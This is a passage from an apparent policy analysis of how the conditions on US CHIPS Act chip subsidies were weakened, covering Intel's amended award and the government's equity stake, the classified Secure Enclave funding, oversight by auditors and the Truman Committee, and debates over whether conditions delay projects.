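GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) confirms that Commerce considered all six projects complete when it amended the award, and that Intel no longer has to report progress on the deleted milestones. One of the six is the new Ohio factory, which Intel had said in February 2025 it would not finish until 2030.

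Commerce kept its right to recover money for late completion, but that right has no practical effect because the project is already complete. The worker and community commitments apply only during the "period of performance", which now ends on the completion date. The clause on foreign entities and prohibited persons has the same time limit, although Intel lists it among the surviving restrictions without mentioning the limit. On the plain wording, both clauses expired when the amendment took effect. The rule on eligible uses also now restricts little, because the final payment matched costs that Intel had already paid.

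The status of the limit on joint research and technology licensing is less clear. Under the 2024 agreement, the clawback term for this limit ended on the last day of the period of performance, and the amendment did not change that definition. Read literally, these terms may mean that Commerce ended its right to recover money for prohibited research. But the amendment kept the guardrail annex in full force, and Intel told investors that the research restrictions continued, so the parties evidently did not mean to drop them.

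The limit on expanding chip production in China and other countries of concern does not have this problem. Congress set it to last ten years from the award, so it binds Intel until November 2034. It is the only surviving condition that clearly still requires something substantial of the company.

### Security value or legal necessity

Commerce may have kept the conditions that served national security, or those it had no legal power to remove. The guardrails fit both explanations, so telling the two explanations apart requires looking at conditions that fit only one.

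| Condition | Served security | In the CHIPS Act | Result in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on expansion in countries of concern | Yes | Yes, for ten years | Kept until November 2034 |
| Limit on joint research and licensing | Yes | Yes, with the term left to the award | Kept, duration unclear |
| Bar on becoming a foreign entity of concern | Yes | Only as a test for applicants | Kept, but expired on completion |
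| Recovery of money for late completion | Indirectly | Yes, with "complete" undefined | Kept, but cannot apply |
| Eligible uses only | Partly | Yes | Kept, with the costs already paid |
| Worker and community investment | Slightly | Yes, with the content left to the company | Kept, but expired on completion |
| Prevailing wages in construction | No | Yes | Deleted from the agreement, still law |
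| Payment by milestone | Indirectly | No | Deleted |
| American research and foundry purchases after a change of control | Yes | No | Deleted |
| Ban on spending the award on listed Chinese telecoms equipment | Yes | No, but in another law | Deleted from the agreement, still law |
| Upside sharing | No | No | Deleted |

The legal explanation fits the evidence better. Commerce gave up the promises on research spending and foundry purchases, which Congress had never required, even though they would have helped keep advanced chipmaking in the United States after a takeover. It kept a clause on jobs for disadvantaged people, which has little to do with security and which the administration probably would not have chosen itself. The wording of the share agreement also supports this explanation, since the parties set out to release Intel from every obligation they legally could.

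The bar on foreign entities of concern is the main exception. Congress forbids Commerce to approve an application from such an entity but does not say what should happen if a recipient becomes one later. Commerce may have kept the clause for security reasons, though not for long. It also kept an indemnity that serves neither purpose, under which Intel must cover up to $2 billion of third-party claims against the government over the projects.

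A condition written into the statute had little protection if Congress had left the important terms to the Commerce Department. Under the U.S. Code, Commerce can waive the clawback for a late project only after formally finding that the company could not foresee or control the delay, and it must notify Congress. Commerce got the effect of a waiver without making that finding by changing the meaning of "complete". Congress probably did not intend this, and Intel warned investors that the courts, Congress or the executive could later decide that all or part of its deal was unauthorised or void.

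The law still requires contractors to pay prevailing wages on construction that CHIPS money supports, but Commerce now has fewer ways to enforce this against Intel. The 2024 agreement let Commerce treat a breach as a default or ask a court to order Intel to comply. The amendment deleted those rights along with the wage annex.

The security argument still had an important effect, but earlier, when Congress wrote the law. Congress set a term for the limit on expansion in China, applied the limit to the company's affiliates and required the company to give notice of planned transactions. Commerce has 90 days to decide whether a transaction would break the agreement, and the company then has 45 days to either prove it has abandoned the plan or repay the full award. The law has only a few lines on worker and community investment and leaves companies to propose the content. Commerce could make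 the commitment to workers ineffective by changing a date, but it could not shorten the limit on expansion in China without a new law. Commerce can still waive repayment, after consulting the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, if the company agrees to measures that reduce the security risk.

### When a threat to claw money back is believable

A simple illustrative model helps explain why a government would accept conditions that it may later be reluctant to enforce. Suppose a firm breaks a condition and the state must decide whether to demand its money back. Let R be the money the state would recover, D the value of deterring other firms, and L the loss to national security if the penalty delays or weakens the firm. The state enforces the condition only if R + D > L.

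Two hypothetical firms have each received $2 billion to build a factory. If either breached its agreement, the state could recover $1 billion and gain $0.3 billion from the example it sets. The firms differ only in how much the country depends on them, which affects both L and the conditions that legislators demand at the start.

| Illustrative figures, $ billion | Ordinary firm | Strategic firm |
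|---|---|---|
| Cost to the firm of meeting its conditions | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Money recovered (R) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deterrence of other firms (D) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Security loss from the penalty (L) | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Does the state enforce? | Yes, since 1.3 > 0.1 | No, since 1.3 < 3.0 |
| What the firm does | Complies, since 0.4 < 1.0 | Can ignore the conditions |

The strategic firm signs an agreement twice as demanding as the ordinary firm's because the threat has made legislators more willing to ask for conditions. But the same threat makes the penalty too damaging to impose, and if the firm's managers understand this, they can agree to almost anything. The public gets $0.4 billion worth of compliance from the ordinary firm and perhaps none from the strategic one, though a $1 billion penalty would have made both comply if the strategic firm had believed it would have to pay.

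For the state to punish the strategic firm, deterrence would have to be worth more than $2 billion, which is possible if many other recipients are watching. A smaller penalty may also work. If taking back $0.2 billion would not threaten the factory, and the security loss is therefore only $0.1 billion, the state has a reason to collect it. The 20% limit for short delays in Intel's first agreement may have made that clawback more credible. But a small penalty can only enforce conditions that cost the firm little to meet.

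Security conditions also differ from the others because a breach can itself damage security. If the firm is sharing sensitive technology with a rival state, and stopping this is worth another $2.5 billion, the benefits of enforcement rise to $3.8 billion and exceed the $3 billion loss. The state can therefore credibly threaten to punish the firm over technology transfer, even if it would never punish the same firm over wages. Substitution would then occur at the enforcement stage, even if legislators had treated all the conditions as equally important.

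The model depends on officials wanting the firm to succeed and weighing the costs of harming it, and they may do neither. In August 2025, the same month as the Intel deal, Commerce cancelled a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, the nonprofit it had chosen to run a national chip research centre. Commerce said the government had set up Natcast illegally. GAO warned that the change of approach could prolong the country's dependence on foreign suppliers. Officials evidently could accept a security loss when a project did not fit the administration's priorities.

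Intel's case also differs from the model because neither side presented the amendment as a response to a breach. Intel said in its press release that ending clawback and profit sharing on the $2.2 billion it had already received would "create permanency of capital". But the model may still explain why Commerce agreed. If officials doubted they would ever demand money back from Intel, the right to do so was worth little to them, and they could exchange it for shares while Intel still wanted to be rid of it.

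The trade was less obviously good for Intel. If Intel expected to reach every milestone, it could expect to receive the remaining $5.7 billion without giving up any shares, and the trade would have gained it only speed and flexibility. It had much more reason to agree if it expected to miss some. Its decision is consistent with doubts about its milestones but does not prove them, because Intel was also negotiating with a president who had just demanded its chief executive's resignation.

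### Whether shares are a stronger condition

Supporters of the deal can argue that the government exchanged weak conditions for a stronger one, and they have a good financial case. The shares were worth $8.9 billion when Intel agreed to issue them and about $44.6 billion on 15 July 2026, at $102.99 a share. Upside sharing could have brought in at most about $4.5 billion.

Shares are also harder for a company to avoid than upside sharing, which depended on accountants separating one factory's cash flow from the rest of the company and so left room to argue about how to allocate costs. Shares rise in value wherever in the company the profit appears. And because the government receives them at the start, it does not have to make a credible threat to enforce payment years later.

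However, the comparison relies on a rise in Intel's share price that nobody could count on in 2025. GAO also notes that upside sharing was meant to keep applicants honest about their profit forecasts rather than to raise money. The Intel shares could not do this because Commerce had already fixed the size of the award.

The shares give the government very little control over Intel. Intel describes the stake as passive, with no board seat or information rights. Commerce must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any that the board does not recommend, unless this would break the law. It can vote freely on proposals that would breach the share agreement, seriously damage Intel's relationship with the federal government or make it harder for Intel to meet its obligations under the deal. A plan to postpone the Ohio factory would not obviously fit any of these exceptions.

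Commerce could not transfer the shares in the first year, and after that it can transfer them only through offerings to a broad group of investors, so it cannot easily threaten to sell its stake to an investor who wants to replace the management.

The warrant has more force. It lets the government buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51% within five years. At the July 2026 share price, the government would gain about $20 billion by exercising it, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. It is a full condition because it prohibits something specific, anyone can check for a breach, and the penalty is large. The penalty is also more credible than a clawback, since diluting shareholders need not take money from the factories. But the warrant does not require Intel to build anything, spend $5 billion a year on research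 or buy from the foundry, as the deleted terms would have done after a change of control.

Ownership may also make the government less willing to be strict with Intel. If it took $1 billion from the company, the value of its stake would fall by roughly $100 million. That loss is too small to determine its decision, but an administration that boasts of its gains on the shares has a political reason not to depress the price. Intel raised the opposite concern, that a shareholder with power over laws and regulations could limit its ability to make deals. The government may well influence the company informally, but the public cannot check whether or why it does.

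### Who had to give up shares

Intel's terms did not become the standard for companies with older awards. An administration official told the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2025 that the government did not plan to seek shares in companies such as TSMC and Micron, which were increasing their investment in the United States. TSMC had promised another $100 billion that March, and Micron another $30 billion in June.

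GAO's figures are consistent with this. Commerce amended agreements with 14 recipients between January 2025 and April 2026, but only two amendments involved equity, Intel's and one that included a warrant from a company GAO does not name. Most of the other changes were milder. Nine recipients changed the terms of their workforce funding, in some cases dropping requirements to provide childcare. One company pushed back the completion of two projects by two years, along with their clawback dates, so that it could add a third project that would start production sooner. Commerce also removed upside sharing from two projects and revised it for another, though most of the 27 projects that had it in July 2025 kept it.

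The other recipients still had to complete milestones to be paid. By April 2026, eleven of them had received money for 24 milestones, all completed by the contractual deadline. Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion in total. Intel had received $7.865 billion of that, or 60%, although its award was only a quarter of the total Commerce had promised.

Equity became a normal part of new awards. Commerce has begun to consider how much equity a company offers when setting the size of its award. USA Rare Earth, which mines and processes metals for magnets, gave shares valued at $277 million for a $277 million grant, and warrants valued at about $302 million for a $1.3 billion loan. Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker, and affiliates of Crucible Metals, a refiner, also gave shares. GAO mentions no equity from the other two new recipients, Bosch and Powerex.

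Commerce applied the same approach to research money, much of which it had freed by cancelling earlier awards. xLight received $150 million to develop a new light source for the machines that print the most advanced chips. SandboxAQ received $500 million to find new materials with AI, and I-Pulse received $250 million for chips that withstand harsh conditions. All three agreed to give the government equity. NIST (2026) described the SandboxAQ stake as minority and non-controlling when it announced the award.

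On 29 July 2026 Commerce signed letters of intent with seven more companies for up to $874 million, subject to further checks and final approval. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* lists up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries to connect AI processors with light instead of copper, $245 million for Kepler to develop a new kind of memory, and $140 million for Multibeam to work on stacking chips. Extropic, Thintronics, OBSIDIA Semiconductors and Aeluma would receive between $30 million and $75 million each. Every company must give the department a minority stake "as a condition for receiving the funds". GlobalFoundries did not have to give up shares for the $1.5 billion factory award it signed in November 2024, so the type of company cannot explain the new requirement.

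Commerce used national competitiveness to justify the spending, but it justified the shares as a return for taxpayers. The financial condition therefore appeared in a security programme without relying on a security argument, which matters for the strengthening hypothesis. The condition also came with fewer demands in one respect, because in April 2026 Commerce changed its call for research proposals to allow direct investments in companies, which would not have to spend the money on any particular research project. The government may get a larger financial return from such a deal while having less say over what the company does for the public.

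Bargaining power explains better than strategic importance which companies gave up shares. TSMC makes the world's most advanced chips, and its Arizona factories are at least as important to American security as a start-up's research on memory. But TSMC had a signed agreement and could finance its factories without the grant, while a start-up applying in 2026 needed the money and had no earlier contract. Intel also had a contract, but its finances were much weaker than TSMC's.

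### Intel's weakness and the new administration

Intel lost $18.8 billion in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) described the deal as part of an effort to revive a "beleaguered" company. According to CRN's *Intel's US Equity Deal*, Lutnick had already been asking technology executives how they might help Intel, including through deals with TSMC, AMD or Micron. A government trying to save a company has a good reason to pay early and stop threatening to take the money back, whether or not the company's products matter to national security.

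Financial trouble alone does not lead to rescue, however. Wolfspeed, an American maker of silicon-carbide chips, had a preliminary CHIPS award of up to $750 million but filed for bankruptcy in June 2025 without receiving a final one. The comparison with Intel is rough because Wolfspeed had no binding agreement for Commerce to amend, but Wolfspeed was also much easier to do without. Tan called Intel the only company that both develops and manufactures leading-edge logic chips, the kind that do a computer's calculations, in the United States. That made Intel's losses a national problem, and the security argument probably mattered most in making an ordinary business failure unacceptable.

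The change of administration explains other parts of the deal. The Trump administration was cutting childcare and similar terms for companies in much better financial health than Intel, and it favoured government shareholdings in other industries too. A Democratic administration might also have helped Intel, but it would probably have tried to keep the labour terms. But the Trump administration's preferences do not explain why Intel lost its milestones, because other recipients kept theirs under the same president.

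Trump also used a security complaint to put pressure on Intel. On 7 August 2025 he demanded that Tan resign, after a Republican senator had questioned Tan's investments in Chinese companies. CRN reports that Trump dropped the demand after a meeting at the White House on 11 August, and that talks on an equity deal then began. The agreements that followed gave the government shares in Intel and left the company with fewer conditions, but added no new restrictions on Tan's or Intel's dealings with China.

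## Secrecy and who can check whether conditions are met

Intel's commercial agreement is public, but its contract under the Secure Enclave programme is not. That contract may contain strict conditions or hardly any, but conditions that no independent party can check are weak because the firm risks little by breaking them.

### From a report to a penalty

A condition works only if information about the firm reaches somebody who can act on it. If a grant requires a builder to pay prevailing wages, the builder has to send in its payroll records, and an auditor has to compare them with the official rates and perhaps talk to workers. The auditor or the agency then publishes the findings, and an official withholds a payment or orders the builder to make up any shortfall. Commerce stopped this process at the first step, without needing secrecy, when it deleted the reporting annex from Intel's agreement.

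Secrecy weakens conditions mostly after the firm has reported. A company can send its records to an official with a security clearance as easily as to any other official. Auditing is harder, because fewer auditors have clearances and the people running a secret programme often decide who needs to know about it. The agency can still impose a penalty, but it usually wants the project to succeed. Almost nothing is published, so no newspaper, union or rival bidder knows enough to complain. The aircraft parts company TransDigm gave its refund only after its overcharging had become a public scandal, so the same audit might have changed nothing if the contract had been classified.

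### How Congress funded Secure Enclave

Secure Enclave is meant to supply advanced chips to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from a special facility. Politico's *‘I don’t know how this happened’* (2024) is based on interviews with more than 30 people about the project's origins. Intelligence agencies had paid Intel to sketch an early version and estimate its cost in a 2018 report. In 2022, according to one person familiar with the negotiations, congressional leaders agreed to fund the project to win over Republican defence hawks whose votes the CHIPS Act needed. They did not mention it in the act.

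The National Security Council then brokered an agreement that Commerce would pay. Senate staff described the agreement as formal but said officials had not codified it, because the projects were classified. Commerce later objected to the bill, and one person said it had agreed only to support the concept. Because of the secrecy, the departments had no public text to settle what they had promised each other.

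Congress settled the dispute in March 2024 through section 546 of the *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024* (2024), which required Commerce to divide the chip money according to a table in an accompanying statement and directions in a "classified annex". The section does not name the programme. According to the Commerce inspector general's status report, *Commerce CHIPS Act Programs* (2025), Congress allocated $1.5 billion for each of 2024 and 2025 and up to $500 million for 2026. Together, these amounts were about 9% of the money for chip factories.

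Some members of Congress knew much more about the plan than others. Leading members of the intelligence committees supported it. Michael McCaul, who co-wrote the CHIPS Act, knew that the law would have a classified component but not that it would cost $3 billion. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected and was told she would lose. Three senators who led the Commerce and Armed Services committees had asked the Commerce Department in October 2023 not to go ahead. They feared that one company would receive the award without competition, and that this would cost much more than the Pentagon's existing system of inspecting and certifying commercial plants. Supporters replied that this system was not secure enough for the most advanced chips, as Federal Times (2024) reported. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because nobody had published the security requirements.

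Secrecy only partly explains why the critics lost. The three senators knew enough to object five months before the vote, but they lost mainly because other committees controlled the money.

Intel won the Secure Enclave award, worth up to $3 billion, in September 2024, and the Pentagon administers it for Commerce. Fortune (2024) reported that officials had considered paying for the project out of Intel's commercial grant but decided to keep the two entirely separate. Readers therefore cannot infer the terms of Secure Enclave from the published conditions on the commercial grant.

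The public can see the recipient, the approximate amount and the general purpose. OpenOMB's *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors (CHIPS)* reproduces a budget document in which White House officials release chip money to Commerce. Secure Enclave appears there as a single line of $2.29 billion with no footnotes. The award had grown from "up to $3 billion" to $3.2 billion by the 2025 share deal, and an outsider cannot tell from those figures whether Intel took on more work or charged more for the same work. The share deal may have made the programme a little easier to follow. Some of the government's shares stay in escrow until the government pays for Secure Enclave, so their release should show when money moves, though not whether Intel delivered anything.

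Congress sees more, since Commerce, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to brief its leaders and oversight committees every three months from June 2024. The appropriations committees also get quarterly reports on the chip fund's balances, but these cover spending rather than performance. Commerce's inspector general gave the programme only a few paragraphs, and GAO left it out of its 2026 review of chip awards without giving a reason.

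Moving the money into Secure Enclave on security grounds left less for the open programme, though it did not loosen any of that programme's existing conditions. Commerce cancelled a planned competition for commercial research facilities and said the new obligation was part of the reason. SkyWater gave up an option on land in Indiana for a $1.8 billion plant that it had expected to create 750 jobs, and Commerce turned down Applied Materials' application for a $4 billion centre in Silicon Valley. Those companies would have competed under published criteria and accepted published kinds of condition.

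### Germany's refusal to disclose its terms with Intel

In June 2023 Germany promised Intel about €10 billion towards two chip factories in Magdeburg. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies and campaigns for conditions on subsidies, filed a freedom of information request for the terms. The government refused to reveal whether there were any conditions at all. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group based in New York, it gave three reasons:

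- Disclosure would cause a "loss of trust" at Intel and so damage relations with the United States.
- Other countries could use the terms to compete for such companies.
- Disclosure would significantly impair the European Commission's review of the subsidy.

None of these arguments concerns military secrets. The first treats a private company's displeasure as a diplomatic problem, which would justify hiding almost any agreement with a large American firm. The second is stronger, because Intel could use a government's published best offer to bargain elsewhere. But that concern applies mainly to the amount, which was already public, and much less to a promise on training or a deadline for opening the plant. The argument about the Commission's review could justify only delaying disclosure until the review ended.

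German politicians could also question the government. The Left party's group in the state parliament of Saxony-Anhalt, where Magdeburg is, sent the state government a long list of questions about the Intel project, according to heise online's *Inflated reports about failing Intel fabs in Magdeburg*. Intel paused its European investments in September 2024 and abandoned the Magdeburg plant in 2025, so nobody will find out whether the terms would have held.

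The comparison with the United States weakens the case that security framing causes secrecy. American politicians talked about chips as a security matter far more than German ministers did, yet Intel's American commercial terms are public and its German ones are not. Disclosure rules account for much of the difference. American securities law requires listed companies to file their important contracts, regardless of how the government views the subject.

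### Lost oversight of chip research

The August 2026 GAO report that covered Intel's amended award also describes how Commerce dismantled much of the chip research programme, including a body of outside advisers. By July 2026 Commerce had cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion Congress had provided.

Commerce cancelled its award to Natcast, the research nonprofit, on legal grounds. The Government Corporation Control Act forbids an agency to set up a corporation to act as an agency unless Congress has specifically authorised it. In 2025 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that Commerce had done this with Natcast, reversing their earlier advice that Natcast was lawful. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, also said he wanted to keep control of federal funds and called Natcast a "semiconductor slush fund", according to Politico (2025). Officials told GAO that they had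 changed their approach to match the administration's priorities.

They gave the same explanation for ending a $285 million award for an institute that would have built digital models of chip production. Another company kept completing milestones on a packaging project from May 2025 to February 2026 while Commerce paid it nothing, and then stopped work. Delivery conditions are supposed to bind the state as well, but Commerce did not keep its side of this agreement.

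The Industrial Advisory Committee had at least 12 seats for people from industry, universities and federal laboratories, and its job included assessing the research programmes. It met five times between December 2022 and August 2024. When its charter came up for renewal in November 2025, Commerce did not appoint new members or write a new charter. Officials told GAO in May 2026 that they were still considering their options, and Commerce has since promised a new committee.

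GAO reports no security reason for any of these decisions, and its warning about dependence on foreign suppliers was a security argument against the cancellations. Commerce weakened outside scrutiny of a strategic programme because a new administration wanted something different. GAO could describe this in detail because the programme was not secret.

Even so, GAO withheld the terms on which several companies gave the government shares or warrants, because the information was proprietary. Commercial confidentiality is thus a second source of secrecy in strategic industries, and it would remain even if politicians stopped citing national security. GAO also cannot compel an agency to act. Commerce accepted all three of GAO's recommendations, which call for plans and timelines within a year, but only Congress can punish the department if it fails to produce them.

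### Secrecy in military buying

The anti-corruption group Transparency International runs the best-known international comparison of safeguards in military spending, the Government Defence Integrity Index. Researchers answer a standard set of questions about each country's laws and practice in five areas: finance, operations, personnel, politics and procurement. Outside experts review the answers, and each country gets a grade from A (very low corruption risk) to F (critical risk). In the 2020 edition, nearly two-thirds of the 86 countries faced high to critical risk (Transparency International UK, 2021).

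The index measures how well institutions guard against corruption, not how much corruption there is. Its researchers count openness as a safeguard, so a secretive government automatically gets a worse grade. The index therefore cannot show that secrecy causes waste. It is also getting old, and the next edition is appearing in stages. *High stakes and weak safeguards* (Clamadieu, Ofori-Mensah and colleagues, 2026) discusses the first wave, which covers only 17 countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

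Transparency International's *Unlocking Access*, published in late 2024, found that officials often rely on blanket security exemptions to withhold information. Few countries require them to apply a public interest test, which weighs the harm from disclosing a document against the benefit. A blanket exemption lets an official withhold the price of army boots as easily as the location of a missile, without having to show that disclosing the price would do any harm.

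### The Truman Committee

Harry Truman's Senate committee is the best evidence that a country can check its contractors in public while fighting a war. Truman, then a senator from Missouri, had toured army camps and seen lumber rotting in the snow while workers stood idle. On 1 March 1941 the Senate unanimously created a committee to investigate defence contracts, chaired by Truman and with a budget of $15,000. Senior officers had opposed it because they remembered a Civil War committee that had meddled in the conduct of the war, according to a Senate history page, *The Truman Committee*. Truman read that committee's reports before his first hearing. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *Fighting Waste* notes that his own committee stayed out of military strategy.

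The Truman Committee could summon witnesses and demand documents, but it could not cancel a contract or fine anyone. Truman hired Hugh Fulton as chief counsel, with a team of young lawyers. The Levin Center's *Harry Truman and the Investigation of Waste, Fraud, and Abuse in WWII* counts 432 public hearings, 300 closed sessions and nearly 1,800 witnesses over seven years. Members from both parties approved all 51 reports unanimously.

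The committee did not depend on contractors' own reports, some of which were false. Truman asked the public on the radio to write in about waste, and thousands did. The committee found that Carnegie-Illinois Steel had falsified quality reports on steel for ships. A letter from a member of the public led it to Wright Aeronautical, which was passing defective aircraft engines. An Army inspector who complained about rough bearings there recalled being told that "during war time we couldn't be too choosey", according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*. Some officers regarded letters to elected officials as insubordination. At Camp Blanding in Florida, investigators found that a builder had doubled its profits by hiring subcontractors, which its contract forbade.

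Bodies other than the Truman Committee had to impose the penalties. The War Department sued Wright, and the Army changed how it awarded contracts. In December 1942 the Justice Department indicted Anaconda Wire and Cable and five employees over defective wire. Defense Media Network's *Senator Harry S Truman and the Truman Committee* treats the indictment as a result of the committee's work.

After Pearl Harbor, critics in the White House and Congress wanted to dissolve the Truman Committee. Members replied that their work had become more important, and the Senate kept extending the committee's life. The committee accepted some secrecy. It met in private when it needed to, and it marked a 1943 draft report on converting factories to civilian production as confidential. In June 1943 Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked Truman to stop inquiring into a huge plant in Washington state, and Truman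 agreed. The plant would make plutonium for the atomic bomb. The committee therefore did not examine one of the most expensive projects of the war.

Estimates of the Truman Committee's savings vary widely. During the war, The American Mercury claimed at least $1 billion. The Levin Center says "it is believed" that the committee saved $10 billion to $15 billion, and HistoryNet traces the $15 billion figure to Truman himself. House Democrats repeated that figure in *A New "Truman" Committee* (2006), which argued for a similar inquiry into contracts of their own time. Nobody seems to have published a calculation behind it. It would amount to about 7% of all war production and construction, and more than the excessive profits that the renegotiation boards identified by going through companies' accounts one at a time.

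The Levin Center's estimate of $250 million saved on military housing is more credible because it concerns one reform, moving the work to the Army Corps of Engineers. It still requires a guess about what the old system would have cost. Even a tenth of that saving would be more than 25 times what the committee spent, which was less than $1 million in seven years.

The committee also chose which conditions to pursue, and it focused on cost, quality and delivery. Black newspapers and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People accused it of avoiding the issue of discrimination by military contractors, which Roosevelt had banned in June 1941. This is some evidence for substitution at the monitoring stage, since a security-minded investigator looked harder at the conditions that affected the war than at one that protected workers.

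### Auditors with security clearances

Governments can have a secret programme's contract checked without publishing it. American auditors, for example, can hold security clearances and examine classified work, but each kind of checker has a weakness.

| Checker | Role in secret programmes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Contract Audit Agency | Cleared auditors examine contractors' costs | Belongs to the Pentagon and only advises its buyers |
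| Pentagon inspector general | Cleared staff audit programmes and investigate fraud | The Secretary of Defense can stop some audits |
| GAO | Cleared staff audit for Congress and can write classified reports | Cannot sue for certain intelligence records |
| Congressional committees | Members receive classified briefings and control funds | Depend heavily on what agencies tell them |

An inspector general works inside a department but reports to Congress as well as to the department's head. The Secretary of Defense can forbid an audit that needs access to intelligence or operational plans if he judges this necessary for national security. The inspector general must then inform Congress, although the public may never learn that the audit was blocked. Presidents can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without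 giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them.

Auditors with access also need records. A company working under an other transaction agreement may not keep the cost accounts that a standard contract would require, so a cleared auditor could enter the plant and still be unable to work out the company's profit.

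Checkers with security clearance also tend to focus on security and delivery. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* requires officials to brief Congress regularly on intelligence programmes that have extra limits on who may know about them. The officials must document how the programmes met requirements set by the Director of National Intelligence and, where relevant, the Secretary of Defense, and these are mostly security and delivery requirements. A programme could meet them all while its contractor underpaid the people who built the plant, and that law would not require the officials giving the briefing to find out.

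## Whether fewer conditions bring faster results

Officials who drop conditions from a strategic programme usually argue that this saves time. Wartime buyers said so about competitive bidding, and supporters of the 2024 chip plant law said so about environmental reviews. If they were right, some of the weakening of conditions in American programmes may have been worthwhile.

### When delay costs more than waste

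A government can later recover some of what it overpays for an air base, but not the time lost waiting for one. The United States followed this reasoning in the Second World War, when the Navy skipped bidding that would have taken at least a year and Congress later let officials take back excessive profits.

Suppose a department plans to spend $10 billion and expects full competition and cost audits to save 10% but delay the work by six months. The checks would save $1 billion, so the department should skip them if each month of delay would cost the country more than about $167 million. A country at war could easily lose more than that, but a country that wants more chip factories by the end of the decade might not, unless it expects a war over Taiwan before then.

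The department also has to be right that the condition causes the delay. If a company drafts a childcare plan while it waits for a building permit, the plan adds no delay.

Conditions that are harmless individually can do harm together. If each of ten requirements has an independent 5% chance of holding up a project, the chance of at least one hold-up is about 40%. Conditions written for other purposes can also drive away the firms best able to do the work, in which case the programme fails at its main purpose.

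### The dispute over "everything-bagel liberalism"

In 2023, after Commerce published its terms for chip subsidies, the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein criticised the habit of adding every worthy goal to every project, which he called "everything-bagel liberalism". He argued that labour and environmental standards had made subsidised housing for homeless people in California slow and expensive to build, and that the CHIPS programme risked the same problem. He did not expect a childcare rule to make a chip factory fail, but he worried about the total burden of requirements on an industry in which American costs were already too high. He also noted that governments often add requirements but rarely remove them.

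Other critics based their case more on the importance of chips. The writer Matthew Yglesias argued that a government that considers chipmaking an important national goal should be willing to sacrifice other causes for it. He was recommending what the erosion hypothesis predicts. Senator Ted Cruz and a dozen Republican colleagues complained to the administration that it was spending public money on social aims.

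In 2025 the political magazine Washington Monthly published a reply arguing that the conditions had put off very few companies, since Commerce had received about 600 statements of interest and applicants had asked for $70 billion, nearly double the money available. Many conditions also matched what the companies already needed. Micron, an American maker of memory chips, was already building a childcare centre across the street from its Idaho headquarters because it was worried about finding workers. It chose a site in New York over one in Texas partly for the reliable water supply, so a plan for environmental risks fitted its own priorities.

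Company spending is better evidence than the number of applicants, because a statement of interest commits a company to nothing and the count shows little about how long the successful applicants then had to wait. TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona from $12 billion to $40 billion after Congress passed the act, and to $65 billion in 2024, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports industrial policy. But TSMC could also claim a tax credit of up to 25% of construction costs, which did not require a childcare or workforce plan. On $65 billion, the credit might be worth as much as $16 billion, compared with a grant of $6.6 billion. TSMC might therefore have built the factories even if it had found the grant's conditions irritating.

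The reply also compared two projects in New York. In 2019 Amazon abandoned plans for a headquarters in New York City after residents and politicians attacked a $3 billion package that officials had negotiated in secret. In 2022 the state created a $10 billion fund for chipmakers that required at least 500 new jobs, lower emissions and prevailing wages, and Micron announced a $100 billion investment that October. The author concluded that conditions make subsidies politically acceptable. The comparison is loose, because Amazon had promised some community benefits and Micron was also expecting federal money. American Compass drew almost the opposite lesson from the federal programme, warning that conditions which Republicans saw as "woke" could deprive the next industrial policy bill of bipartisan support.

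### What the dates show

Intel's Ohio factories provide a useful test because the company started building early and later blamed the government for a delay.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | The CHIPS Act becomes law |
| September 2022 | Intel breaks ground in Ohio |
| February 2023 | Commerce publishes its funding terms |
| March 2024 | Intel and Commerce announce a preliminary award |
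| November 2024 | Intel and Commerce sign the final agreement |
| January 2025 | Intel has received its first $2.2 billion |
| February 2025 | Intel postpones completion of the first Ohio factory to 2030 |

The conditions cannot have delayed the start of construction, since Intel broke ground five months before Commerce published them and TSMC had begun building in Arizona in 2021. But Commerce took 21 months to sign with Intel after publishing its terms, and the wait mattered to the companies. Intel cited slow CHIPS funding when it announced a delay in Ohio in early 2024. TSMC cited uncertainty about federal support when it pushed back production dates in Arizona, and Samsung's Texas project was also reportedly hurt by slow payments.

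Klein's critics therefore understate the problem if they suggest the programme ran smoothly. The companies were complaining about slow money, but social conditions were only one possible cause. Commerce had to staff a new office, work through hundreds of applications, check each company's finances, and negotiate milestones, upside sharing and limits on China. Neither side has shown how much of the 21 months went on childcare and workforce plans.

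Companies also have an interest in blaming the government for delays. Intel postponed its Ohio project again a month after receiving $2.2 billion, when it was cutting investment because of heavy losses, so slow payments can hardly explain the longer delay.

Companies and officials also blamed permitting and a shortage of workers for delays. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in 2023 that full environmental reviews could delay projects by "up to years", and Congress later exempted many projects from them. TSMC attributed its 2023 delay in Arizona partly to a shortage of skilled workers. Removing a review would save time, but removing a training requirement might slow projects down.

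### How European approval took up to five years

Chip companies in Europe waited much longer for money from Important Projects of Common European Interest, the exception that lets EU governments subsidise strategic industries. *The costs of conditionality* (Schmitz, Seidl and Wuttke, 2025) studied these projects through official documents and 18 interviews with officials and firms. The ten projects approved by then involved €37.2 billion in state aid for 247 companies in 22 member states, wider participation than Schmitz's later essay implies.

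A company has to prove, with evidence such as records of internal discussions, that without aid it would cancel the project, shrink it or take much longer over it. It also calculates a "funding gap", the amount by which the project's costs exceed its expected revenues in today's money. If a factory would cost €800 million and earn €600 million, the gap is €200 million, and the government can pay no more than that. The project must also go beyond the most advanced technology in the world and benefit other firms.

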